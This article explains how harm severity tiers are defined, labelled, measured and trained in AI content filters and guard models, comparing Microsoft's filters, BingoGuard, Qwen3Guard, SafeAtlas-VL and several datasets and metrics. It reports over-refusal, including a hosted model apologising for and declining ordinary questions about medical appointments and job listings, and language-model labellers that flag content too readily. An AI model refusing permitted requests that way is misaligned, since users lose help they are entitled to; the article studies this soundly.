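# Encoding harm severity in safety training: separate classes, nested labels and ordinal scores

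## What are severity tiers, and which mistakes matter?

Severity tiers are ordered grades of harm, such as safe, low, moderate and severe, that people or software give to text or images. Companies that offer AI chatbots use them to sort user prompts and model responses and decide what to block. Older moderation tools sorted content into only two groups. Microsoft's Content Moderator, for example, gave a yes-or-no answer for each type of content. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* lists multiple severity levels as one of the main differences in the newer service.

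On a scale with more than two tiers, labelling a severe item moderate is a smaller mistake than labelling it safe, and whoever trains the system has to choose whether training should reflect that. The two outcomes that matter most to users are over-refusals and severe misses. An over-refusal occurs when the system refuses or blocks a request or response it should have allowed, such as a question about killing a frozen computer process. A severe miss occurs when the system allows an item whose true tier is the most severe. Under-classification means giving an item a less severe tier than its true one. It does not always lead to a severe miss, because a system that labels a severe item moderate may still block it.

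### Guard models and refusal training

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is harmful. It is separate from the model that answers the user. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how the filter works for the OpenAI models that the company hosts. The filter checks the prompt first, and if it finds harm at a level the customer has chosen to block, the application receives an error instead of an answer. Otherwise the model writes a response and the filter checks that too. A response that fails normally comes back without its content, with a code identifying the filter as the reason. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, so a severe item can reach a user however good the classifier is.

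Refusal training changes the answering model itself. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals until it declines such requests in its own words. The judgement of how bad a request is and the decision to decline it happen together inside the model. It outputs only its reply to the user, without a severity tier.

A model's training and its content filter can treat the same request differently. In Microsoft's exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students ask GPT-4.1 for an offensive joke about Scotsmen. Microsoft tells them that the model may "self-censor" because of its training, while the default filter may let the request pass. Operators can adjust the filter but not the model's training, which makes over-refusals hard to trace. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported that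 a hosted model refused ordinary requests about medical appointments and job listings, although the filters for violence and self-harm blocked only the most severe level. The model replied with a plain-text apology, which is the form a trained refusal takes. People who answered the post suspected a fixed safety layer, stricter behaviour in the newer model or server load. Moving to another data-centre region ended the refusals, but nobody established the cause.

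### Why safe and unsafe are not enough

A binary guard learns the line between safe and unsafe from its training labels, and every platform that installs the guard inherits that line. But platforms need the line in different places. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X, which permits consensually produced adult content if the poster labels it, and some Reddit communities, which require posts suitable for a general audience. The same adult post should pass on X but be blocked in those communities. The platforms differ in strictness, the tier from which a deployment starts to block content.

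*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about responses. Answers to a request for bomb-making help can range from a flat refusal, through a discussion of why such acts are illegal, to working instructions with encouragement. If one label covers everything past the refusal, a permissive platform will block too much or a cautious one will block too little.

The obvious repair is to keep the binary guard and move its threshold, so that a strict platform blocks anything with, say, a 20% chance of being unsafe and a lenient one waits for 80%. Ding and colleagues tested this. They built a benchmark called FlexBench, with 4,000 items that human annotators had graded on five tiers, and scored guards under three levels of strictness: strict (only benign items pass), moderate (benign and low pass) and loose (everything below high passes). For each level they re-tuned the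 threshold of the open-source guards on separate data. Performance still varied a great deal. On prompts, the F1 score of Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard from Alibaba, fell by 19.2% between the strict and the loose setting, and the drop from best to worst setting for Yin and colleagues' BingoGuard was 15.7%. GPT-5, which received written instructions for each setting, lost more than 8%. (F1 combines two error rates into one number. Its definition below also explains part of these drops.)

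Moving the threshold fails because the probability a guard gives to "unsafe" measures its confidence that an item is unsafe, not how severe the harm is. Yin and colleagues found that this probability correlates only weakly with the severity of the response, and that guards are over-confident on the milder harmful responses. For example, a guard can reasonably give 0.99 to a crude insult that is clearly unsafe but minor, and 0.60 to a veiled plan for an attack that is ambiguous but grave. A lenient platform that raises the threshold to 0.80 will then block the insult and allow the plan.

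### A deployed scale: Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft grades content in four harm categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. Each category has four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). One text can fall into several categories and receive a separate level in each. Microsoft says the levels should measure how severe the consequences of showing the content are. It also describes a finer underlying scale of 0 to 7, which the service can reduce to four steps by merging neighbouring pairs. Judging by the example sentences for the two scales, safe corresponds to 0–1, low to 2–3, medium to 4–5 and high to 6–7.

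The table shows the levels for violent text and what happens to each under the three settings that any customer can choose.

| Level | Typical violent text at this level | Blocking from low up | Blocking from medium up (default) | Blocking only high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Violent words in harmless use: history, medicine, hunting, figures of speech | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Low | Violence in fiction without glorification; personal experiences; prejudiced opinions about violence | blocked | allowed | allowed |
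| Medium | Graphic descriptions, threats, bullying, instructions for violent acts | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| High | Terrorist propaganda and recruitment, planning of attacks | blocked | blocked | blocked |

By default, the filters block content rated medium or higher in all four categories, in both prompts and responses. Customers can change this setting for each category, and separately for prompts and responses. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, only customers with special approval can turn the filters off or keep the labels without blocking anything. When labels are enabled, Microsoft returns the category, the severity level and whether it filtered the content, so a customer can log low-severity content that it chose to allow.

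Every blocking setting has drawbacks. Microsoft's low level for self-harm includes people who describe their own experiences and ask for help, so blocking from low up turns away some of the people a crisis-aware service would most want to answer. In a milder case from Microsoft's exercise, "What should I do if I cut myself?" gets an ordinary answer under the default filter but may be blocked after the student sets every category to the strictest level. Blocking only the high level lets through more serious material. One of Microsoft's examples of *medium* violence is advice on killing a stranger without being caught, and a customer who uses this setting has chosen to let such a text through even when the classifier labels it correctly.

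The names of the settings have also caused mistakes. Microsoft's documentation calls the low threshold, which flags everything from low severity up, the "least restrictive" setting, and the high threshold, which flags only the worst content, the "most restrictive". This is backwards, and Microsoft's page on configuring filters correctly describes blocking from low up as the strictest choice. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, reports that Microsoft's support staff recommended "high" to let more content through, but the filter blocked more when Kumar tried it. In the portal, "high" apparently meant a high degree of blocking. This is one customer's test, and Microsoft did not confirm the result on the page where Kumar posted it, but a customer who misreads the menu will get over-refusals or severe misses that a better classifier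 would not fix. Naming the tier where blocking starts avoids the problem.

Settings can also conflict between layers. Microsoft lets customers attach a set of controls, called a guardrail, to a model and another to an agent. An agent is a model that can act through software tools, and its guardrail replaces the model's entirely. In Microsoft's example, the model has a high threshold for violence and the agent has a low one, so the low threshold applies to what users send and receive. Nothing checks the agent's exchanges with its tools for violence, because its guardrail has no control there. By November 2026, organisations could use a central policy to require harmful-content filtering across all their deployments, according to Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*.

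Microsoft describes its classifiers as "neural multiclass classification models", which means they output one of several classes. We can't tell from this description whether training used the order of the levels.

### Three ways to encode the tiers

Separate-class encoding trains the tiers as unrelated categories, so every wrong tier counts as equally wrong. Guards that write their verdict as text usually work this way. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, in discussing its own five-level guard for images and text, that standard training treats the level names as text tokens (the units of text a language model produces) and does not encode how far apart the levels are.

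Ordinal encoding trains the tiers as an ordered scale and penalises a mistake more the further the predicted tier is from the correct one. Wang and colleagues add a small component to their trained model that places each item on a line of risk and learns four cut points that divide the line into five levels. The component also gives each item a continuous score, so two items in the same level can have different scores. The method assumes that items can be ordered along a single line, which is questionable for harm because one text can be graphic but harmless in intent, while another can be blandly worded but dangerous in use.

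Nested encoding trains the tiers as branches of a tree, for example by first deciding whether an item is safe or harmful, then how harmful it is. Ding and colleagues observe that earlier guards with severity levels predict the level only after they have classified an item as unsafe. Labelling a severe item moderate is an error only in the second decision, while labelling it safe is an error in the first. Nested encoding therefore depends heavily on the first decision, because a severe item classified as safe is never graded.

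### Probabilities, thresholds and a worked example

This example uses four tiers: 0 safe, 1 low, 2 moderate and 3 severe. A classifier usually produces a probability for each tier, and the probabilities add up to 1. (For a binary guard that answers in words, Ding and colleagues calculate the probability of "unsafe" from the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, as e^u / (e^u + e^s), where u is the score for "unsafe" and s the score for "safe".) Suppose an item is truly severe, and two models judge it as follows.

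| | Safe | Low | Moderate | Severe | Most probable tier | Probability of moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | safe | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | moderate | 0.90 |

Both models rate the wrong tier as most probable, but model A is off by three tiers and model B by only one. If the deployment acts on the most probable tier and blocks anything rated moderate or above, it blocks the item under model B but allows it under model A, which is a severe miss.

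A deployment can also use the probabilities directly, blocking an item when its probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "moderate or worse", the outcome is the same as before, since 0.45 is below the threshold and 0.90 is above it. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block model A's item, but it would also block every safe item to which model A gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The operator would have fewer severe misses and more over-refusals. The threshold is different from strictness, which sets the tiers the operator wants to keep out. Once those tiers are chosen, the threshold sets how probable it must be that an item belongs to them before the system blocks it. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

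Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification, the number that training is designed to reduce. For one item, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. A model that gives the true class probability 1 has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Models A and B both gave "severe" a probability of 0.40, so both have a loss of −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The two predictions are equally good by this measure because the loss doesn't depend on how each model divided the remaining 0.60 among the other classes.

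A model is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If model A is calibrated, about 40% of the items it gives a 0.40 chance of being severe are severe. A single item can't show whether this holds. A good model could make model A's prediction, even though it looks worse than model B's for this item. For example, a sentence that could be either a song lyric or a real threat should get high probabilities at both ends of the scale and little in between. A guard can also be calibrated without being useful. If 2% of a platform's traffic is severe, a guard that gives every item a 0.02 chance of being severe is perfectly calibrated on that question but can't tell one item from another.

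### Measuring the mistakes

The over-refusal rate is the share of allowable items that a deployment blocks, and the severe miss rate is the share of *truly severe* items that it allows. Because the denominators differ, equal rates can mean very different numbers of mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 requests are severe and the rest are safe, a deployment with a 10% rate on both measures blocks 998 safe requests and allows two severe ones.

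Most published results use other measures, such as F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful) and recall (the share of truly harmful items that the guard flags). F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful items correctly flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A false alarm therefore lowers F1 by about as much as a miss. With several tiers, researchers often compute F1 for each tier and average the results, which gives macro F1.

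F1 also depends on the share of harmful items in the test. A guard that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.90 if half the test items are harmful, but 0.82 if a quarter are. In FlexBench, half the items are benign and the other four tiers have equal shares, so the items that count as unsafe make up 50% of the test under the strict setting and 25% under the loose one. This difference probably explains part of Qwen3Guard's fall in F1 between the two settings. But the fall is 19.2%, much larger than in the example, so the guard does seem to have trouble with changing strictness, though less than the headline figure suggests.

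Three further measures take account of the order of the tiers. Mean absolute error is the average number of tiers between the prediction and the truth. Within-one accuracy is the share of predictions that are right or one tier off. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and weights each mistake in proportion to the square of its distance. On a scale of four tiers, a mistake of one tier has weight 1/9, of two tiers 4/9 and of three tiers 1. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total weight of the mistakes to the total expected if predictions and true tiers were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

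Some evaluations avoid choosing a threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Commercial filters often return ordered levels instead of probabilities, so Tasawong and colleagues first had to convert those levels into numbers.

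None of these summary scores distinguishes over-refusals from severe misses. Suppose a test has 100 safe and 100 severe items. Classifier X labels 10 severe items safe, classifier Y labels 10 safe items severe, and neither makes any other mistakes.

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Within-one accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 |
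| Macro F1 over the two tiers present | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1 for the severe tier | 0.947 | 0.952 |
| Severe miss rate | 10% | 0% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 10% |

Classifiers X and Y are each off by three tiers on 10 of 200 items, so both have a mean absolute error of 30/200, or 0.15. Metrics that account for tier order do no better here than plain accuracy, because they measure how far off a mistake is and ignore its direction. F1 for the severe tier differs by only 0.005. A developer comparing these scores would hardly notice that one guard lets through one severe item in ten while the other blocks one innocent request in ten.

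Distance can also understate a mistake. Suppose classifier Z labels 10 of the severe items *moderate* and gets everything else right. Its mean absolute error is only 0.05 and its within-one accuracy is 100%. If the deployment blocks everything from moderate up, these mistakes don't change what gets blocked, and Z has no severe misses. If it blocks only severe items, Z has the same severe miss rate as X. A mistake does damage when it crosses the threshold where blocking starts, even if it is off by only one tier.

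Real evaluations show the same disagreement between measures. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis. A psychiatrist graded each post on four levels of risk (Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt), and the researchers compared several automatic methods against those grades. "High-risk F1" in the table is the F1 score for distinguishing the upper two levels from the lower two.

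| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean absolute error | Within-one accuracy | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation scores, weighted | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.680 | 0.855 | **0.860** |
| Word-frequency classifier (logistic regression) | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.669 | 0.833 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a clinician's prompt | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.587 | **0.928** | 0.855 |
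| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a clinician's prompt | **0.591** | **0.562** | **0.696** | **0.537** | 0.888 | 0.836 |
| Random guessing | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.000 | 1.329 | 0.586 | 0.565 |

Three different methods rank first, depending on the column of the table. OpenAI's moderation scores and Llama have the same accuracy to three decimal places, but Llama is clearly better on every measure that takes the order of the levels into account. The word-frequency classifier has the second-best accuracy in the table, even though it never predicted Ideation, the rarest level. That omission barely lowers its accuracy but lowers its macro F1 much more.

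Two of the columns also make performance look better than it is. Random guesses fall within one tier 58.6% of the time, which makes a within-one accuracy of 0.85 less impressive. About 65% of the posts belong to the upper two levels, so labeling every post high-risk would give a high-risk F1 of 0.79. GPT-4o, which Krishnan and colleagues also tested, scored lower, at 0.724.

The ranking of the methods deserves some caution, because the psychiatrist who graded the posts also wrote the language models' prompt. The moderation scores wrongly placed 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level. Misplacing the Behavior posts does not lower high-risk F1, because Behavior and Attempt both count as high-risk, but on a platform that sends emergency help at the top level, it would trigger 69 unnecessary emergency responses.

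## What do severity labels measure, and do annotators agree on them?

Measures such as mean absolute error compare predicted tiers with labels that are treated as correct. People or software assigned those labels, and levels with similar names often measure different things in different datasets.

### Four things one label can stand for

An ordered label can stand for the size of a harm, its likelihood, confidence that the content breaks a rule, or disagreement between judges.

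Ranking texts by the size of the possible harm can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected harm, which also accounts for likelihood. Instructions for making a nerve agent could lead to a thousand deaths, but hardly any reader could carry them out. Instructions for an overdose of a common painkiller could lead to one death, and almost any reader could follow them. Suppose one reader in 10 million would make and use the nerve agent, and one in 1,000 would take the overdose. The expected number of deaths per reader is then 0.0001 for the nerve agent and 0.001 for the painkiller, so the painkiller text ranks higher on expected harm despite ranking lower on size.

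Confidence that a text is harmful is also different from severity, as the earlier example of the crude insult and the veiled attack plan showed. Annotators can also disagree about a text because its meaning is unclear or because they hold different values, and neither reason makes the harm moderate.

Some commercial filters block content based on its probability of being unsafe, not the severity of the harm. Google's *Safety settings*, a documentation page for developers who use its Gemini models, describes one such filter. It compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many people would consider the second more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that its platform gives each harm category one score for probability and another for severity.

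Yin and colleagues compared the probability that guard models gave to "unsafe" with the severity level of responses that were all unsafe. For two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily from level 1 to level 4. Llama Guard 3 and the team's own model, BingoGuard, gave averages above 0.9 at every level. The test set also contained 279 queries with more than one response. Ranking those responses by probability contradicted the ranking by severity for 56 queries (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard. The rankings matched for most queries, so the probability does carry some information about severity. But BingoGuard had the most mismatches even though its training included severity levels, so training a guard to predict severity levels doesn't turn its "unsafe" probability into a severity score.

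### What an ordinal loss takes for granted

An ordinal loss penalises distant mistakes more than near ones, which makes sense if the labels measure some quantity that increases from safe to moderate to severe. If "moderate" instead means that judges disagreed, some moderate items may be harmless and others seriously harmful. The loss would still treat "moderate" as a near miss for both, and a model could keep its loss down by labelling every doubtful item moderate.

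Averaging the ratings of several annotators creates exactly this confusion. Suppose six annotators rate a comment on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive). Six ratings of 1 have a mean of 1, and so do three ratings of 0 and three of 2. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" that separates the two cases:

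2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. Six ratings of 1 give an index of 0, and the even split gives 1. One comment in their data criticises men who call their girlfriends degrading names. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8, so a label of "moderately offensive" would not match any annotator's opinion. Some annotators apparently reacted to the quoted words and others to the point of the comment.

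Models can't easily predict from an item's text how much annotators will disagree about it. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict the variance in each item's ratings on three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, and the models often underestimated disagreement on the most divided items.

A loss that counts how many tiers a label is off by also assumes that all the steps are equal. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that perceived severity grew exponentially as content got worse. Suppose low, moderate and severe items have perceived severities of 1, 3 and 9. Labelling a severe item moderate then understates its severity by 6, while labelling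 a moderate item low understates it by 2. The loss penalizes both mistakes equally, so it gives too little weight to labelling severe items too low.

### How four datasets assign their levels

Of the four datasets compared here, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to grading the size of harm. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 19 harm categories and, for unsafe pairs, one of three severity levels. The levels depend on the harm's impact and the response it would require. Minor harm causes slight discomfort that people can deal with themselves. Moderate harm can include serious damage to individuals and needs a government agency or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. The scheme's sources include film and video game ratings, American emergency management and Anthropic's policy for scaling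 up its models.

The definitions do not always fit the examples. Minor harm is supposed to break no law, but its examples include leaving a restaurant without paying and small-scale online extortion. The threshold for the top level is also very high. The death of one person counts as moderate, so a deployment could allow help with a murder and still have no severe misses on this scale.

BingoGuard's levels run from 0 (safe) to 4 and mix several quantities. Yin and colleagues worked with ethics specialists to choose seven dimensions:

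- whether the intention is educational or malicious
- whether the text discusses, instructs or endorses
- whether it affects individuals or groups
- whether it is harmful in every context or only in some
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions
- whether it warns against the harm or supports it
- whether it is graphic

They then wrote a rubric for each of 11 topics. In the privacy rubric, general discussion of data breaches is level 1, general methods are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and a strategy for breaking into a government computer system is level 4.

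The context dimension brings confidence into the severity scale, because annotators must grade a response with several possible readings by the least severe one. For example, a text about "coke" could mean cocaine or Coca-Cola. This rule should reduce over-refusals, but it gives veiled threats a low label, and a guard trained on these labels will learn to rate such threats too low. Level 1 covers news reports, statistics and educational material about harmful subjects, so a deployment that blocks from level 1 up would refuse much that other policies allow. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of the training data for the safe/unsafe decision because including it had lowered their guard's performance on other benchmarks.

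Yin and colleagues also labelled much of the training data indirectly. Chat models rewrote harmful responses to fit each level, and human annotators kept between 273 and 502 good examples per level. The researchers then trained separate text generators on the examples for each level. In the training data, a response's severity label is the level of the generator that wrote it. Experts checked the labels of the 988 test responses.

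Qwen3Guard has three levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. In its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen (2025), the team behind Alibaba's language models, calls these severity levels but defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which the policies of different applications disagree. Such examples were rare in the data, so the team produced the label with models. It split the training data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose guard on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of guards then judged the other half, and any item on which the two conflicted became controversial. (The report contradicts itself about the ratios. It says that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, but later describes the strict guard as the one that received them.)

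This procedure finds items near the border between safe and unsafe, which are not necessarily moderately harmful. For example, a petty insult that both guards flag would be labeled unsafe, while a veiled attack plan that only the strict guard flags would be labeled controversial. Qwen3Guard's loose mode treats controversial items as safe, so it would let the plan through.

SafeAtlas-VL grades requests and responses about images on five levels, which Wang and colleagues derived from the verdicts of three existing guards. Qwen3Guard gives one of three verdicts, while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 each give one of two, so there are 12 possible combinations. Wang and colleagues ran the guards on two datasets already labeled safe or unsafe, calculated how often each combination occurred with an unsafe item, and grouped combinations with similar rates.

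| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core (all three guards say safe) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all three guards say unsafe) | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The rates rise at every level, so these labels lie on one scale and an ordinal loss suits them, but the scale measures confidence, not severity. The top level contains whatever all three guards recognise as unsafe, whether it is an insult or instructions for a bomb, so avoiding misses at this level is not the same as avoiding severe misses. Some of the disagreement is also unrelated to how harmful the content is. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so it can differ from the other two guards because the harm is in the picture. For judgements of images alone, Wang and colleagues had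 GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each grade the image and kept only the images on which they agreed. "Boundary uncertain" therefore means something different for an image than for a request.

### Does "moderate" mean the same in every category?

PKU-SafeRLHF tries to use one severity scale for all its categories. The scale has no severe level for copyright violations, because no example seemed bad enough, and no minor level for human trafficking. BingoGuard's rubrics define all four levels for every topic, so level 4 means roughly the worst content in that topic. The table applies both sets of definitions to similar content.

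| Content | PKU-SafeRLHF | BingoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, approving instructions for biological weapons | severe | level 4 |
| Instructions for suicide | moderate, if one life is at risk | level 4 |
| Curses aimed at an ethnic group | probably minor for a one-off remark; severe if organised and followed by violence | level 4 |
| Song lyrics or book passages copied without credit | minor or moderate | level 4 |

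A deployment that blocked only BingoGuard's level 4 would refuse to print song lyrics but allow detailed instructions for obtaining illegal guns, which are level 3. An operator can avoid this by setting the strictness separately for each category, as Microsoft's filters allow. The problem is harder to fix in training. If a developer applies one ordinal loss to all topics pooled together, the model learns that copied lyrics and biological weapons are equally far from safe. Grading each topic on its own scale would avoid this, but the levels could then no longer be used to compare the severity of items from different topics.

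Even a carefully written common scale will not match everyone's judgments of severity. Jiang and colleagues found the exponential pattern in all eight countries, but the countries differed significantly in which content they rated as more severe.

### How far annotators agree

Yin and colleagues tested BingoGuard's rubrics by having at least three annotators grade each of 200 test responses. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators that counts every disagreement equally, was 0.53. If all five levels were equally common, two annotators would agree by chance 20% of the time, and a kappa of 0.53 would mean they chose the same level about 62% of the time. Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, which counts distant disagreements more heavily than near ones, was 0.67. The higher value suggests many disagreements were between neighbouring levels. At least five of the annotators were authors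 of the paper, so moderators who know the rubrics less well would probably agree less.

Ji and colleagues report higher agreement for PKU-SafeRLHF, between 82% and 88% for each pairing of GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality controllers, the project manager and researchers. These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance. If safe and unsafe labels were equally common, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.70. Agreement with GPT-4 is high partly because annotators saw its recommended label and reasoning before they decided, and GPT-4 then inspected a sample of their work and sent back any batch with a pass rate below 80%.

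For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 500 pairs of items each, choosing the riskier item or calling a tie. When the dataset gave both items the same level, the annotators called a tie 67.6% of the time. The table shows the results for items at different levels.

| Distance between the levels | Same order as the dataset | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
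| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

People's judgments of risk therefore broadly follow a scale based on agreement among three guards, probably because very harmful items are often also easy to recognise. This doesn't show that the levels measure severity, since "riskier" can refer to the size of a harm, its likelihood or the annotator's certainty. The labels did worse when people graded items directly. Five annotators assigned levels to another 600 items, and the dataset's label matched their most common choice in 52.5% of cases. It was within one level of that choice in 83.8% of cases, so about one in six labels was off by two or more levels.

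Without a shared rubric, agreement can be much lower. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), people from different demographic groups rated how harmful they personally found a set of images, and reliability between raters averaged only 0.25. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), groups also differed in how closely their scores followed expert judgements of severity. Latinx raters' scores followed them least closely for sexual content but were among the closest for bias, while East Asian raters' scores were the least responsive for violence. A dataset's severity tiers can therefore depend on which raters graded each category.

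### Hate speech on a measured scale

Instead of asking annotators for a severity level, researchers can ask simpler questions and calculate the level from the answers. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this for 50,070 social media comments. They recruited 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment, for example whether it insulted, dehumanised or called for violence against a group. A Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, turned the answers into one score per comment:

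log(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that an annotator gives answer k to a question, and p_{k−1} is the probability of the next milder answer. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about insults. α is the annotator's threshold for calling something hateful, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of answer k. If θ = 2, δ = 1 and τ_k = 0, the log-odds for an annotator with α = 0.5 are 0.5, so that annotator is about 1.6 times as likely to give the more hateful answer as the milder one. An annotator with α = −0.5 is about 4.5 times as likely to do so.

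The scores form an interval scale, so equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on it. One extra point of θ always multiplies the odds of the more hateful answer by about 2.7. A developer therefore has better grounds for penalising mistakes by distance with these scores than with level numbers.

Under this model, good annotators with different thresholds should often give different answers. The model corrects for the difference as long as each annotator applies a consistent standard. Kennedy and colleagues add that annotators can agree with one another and share the same bias, so high agreement doesn't make the labels right.

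Their comment scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to separate five or six levels, whereas their original theory had eight, ranging from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They also trained a language model to predict the ten answers, once as ordered options and once as unrelated categories, and then converted its predictions into scores. The ordinal version had a mean absolute error of 0.858 and the categorical version 0.849, so the ordinal loss didn't help, possibly because the conversion restores the order of the answers in both versions.

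Annotators had trouble with fine distinctions at the severe end. The questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide originally had five answers each, but a later version of the scale reduced these to two because that fitted the data better. Sachdeva and Boudol describe this change in *Rating the Raters* (2026). They also gave the same questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A scale built only from the models' answers ranked comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.916), but the models needed stronger evidence than people did to endorse the most severe descriptions.

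All nine models flagged content more readily overall than the median human annotator. They were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" and generally less likely than expected to report dehumanisation, violence or genocide. Developers who use such models to label training data may therefore get too many mildly harmful items, which leads to over-refusals, and too few severe ones. Sachdeva and Boudol compared 33 models and found that the general tendency to flag was weaker in more capable ones.

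The models' answers to the most severe questions were also not properly ordered. On a working scale, the threshold τ_k rises with each answer, because a comment should have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree". The thresholds did not consistently rise for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When a threshold is lower than the one before it, the answer between them is not the most likely one for any comment, so it doesn't work as a separate level. Measuring agreement between the models did not reveal this problem, since Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758, higher than for BingoGuard's human annotators.

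The models' thresholds also depended on which group a comment attacked. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. If a developer trains a guard on these models' labels and blocks every comment at or above a fixed tier, the guard may block one comment but allow an equally hateful one about a different group.

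## What happens when tiers are trained as separate classes?

Most guards are existing language models trained to write the name of the tier as ordinary text, whatever the tiers measure. For BingoGuard's severity task, Yin and colleagues give the model a conversation, its topic and the rubric for that topic, and train it to write a level from 0 to 4. Qwen3Guard writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", followed by a harm category. A second version of Qwen3Guard, which checks a response while another model is still writing it, has an extra output layer that gives a probability for each of the three classes after every token. Both versions are trained with cross-entropy, so both use separate-class encoding.

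### How cross-entropy treats near and distant mistakes

When a guard writes its verdict as text, the loss adds up over everything it has to write. If the output is a tier followed by a harm category, the loss for one item is

−ln P(tier) − ln P(category | tier)

Suppose a guard gives the correct tier a probability of 0.90 and the correct category a probability of 0.40. The tier then adds 0.11 to the loss and the category adds 0.92. Training on this item therefore goes mostly toward improving the category prediction, which a deployment that blocks by tier alone doesn't use.

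The tier's part of the loss doesn't depend on how far the predicted tiers are from the true one. Models A and B from the earlier example have the same loss (0.916), although A's top choice is "safe" and B's is "moderate". The two models also get the same amount of correction. Training adjusts the raw score behind each tier's probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to each score is p − y, where p is the tier's probability and y is 1 for the true tier and 0 for the others. Training lowers a score when its slope is positive.

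| | Safe | Low | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for model A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.60 |
| Slope for model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

Training lowers A's score for "safe" as strongly as it lowers B's score for "moderate". *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) makes the same objection to cross-entropy for grading knee osteoarthritis, where confusing neighbouring grades matters less than confusing distant ones. *Comparator Loss* (2025), on scoring illness severity from speech, adds that cross-entropy doesn't encode the order of the categories.

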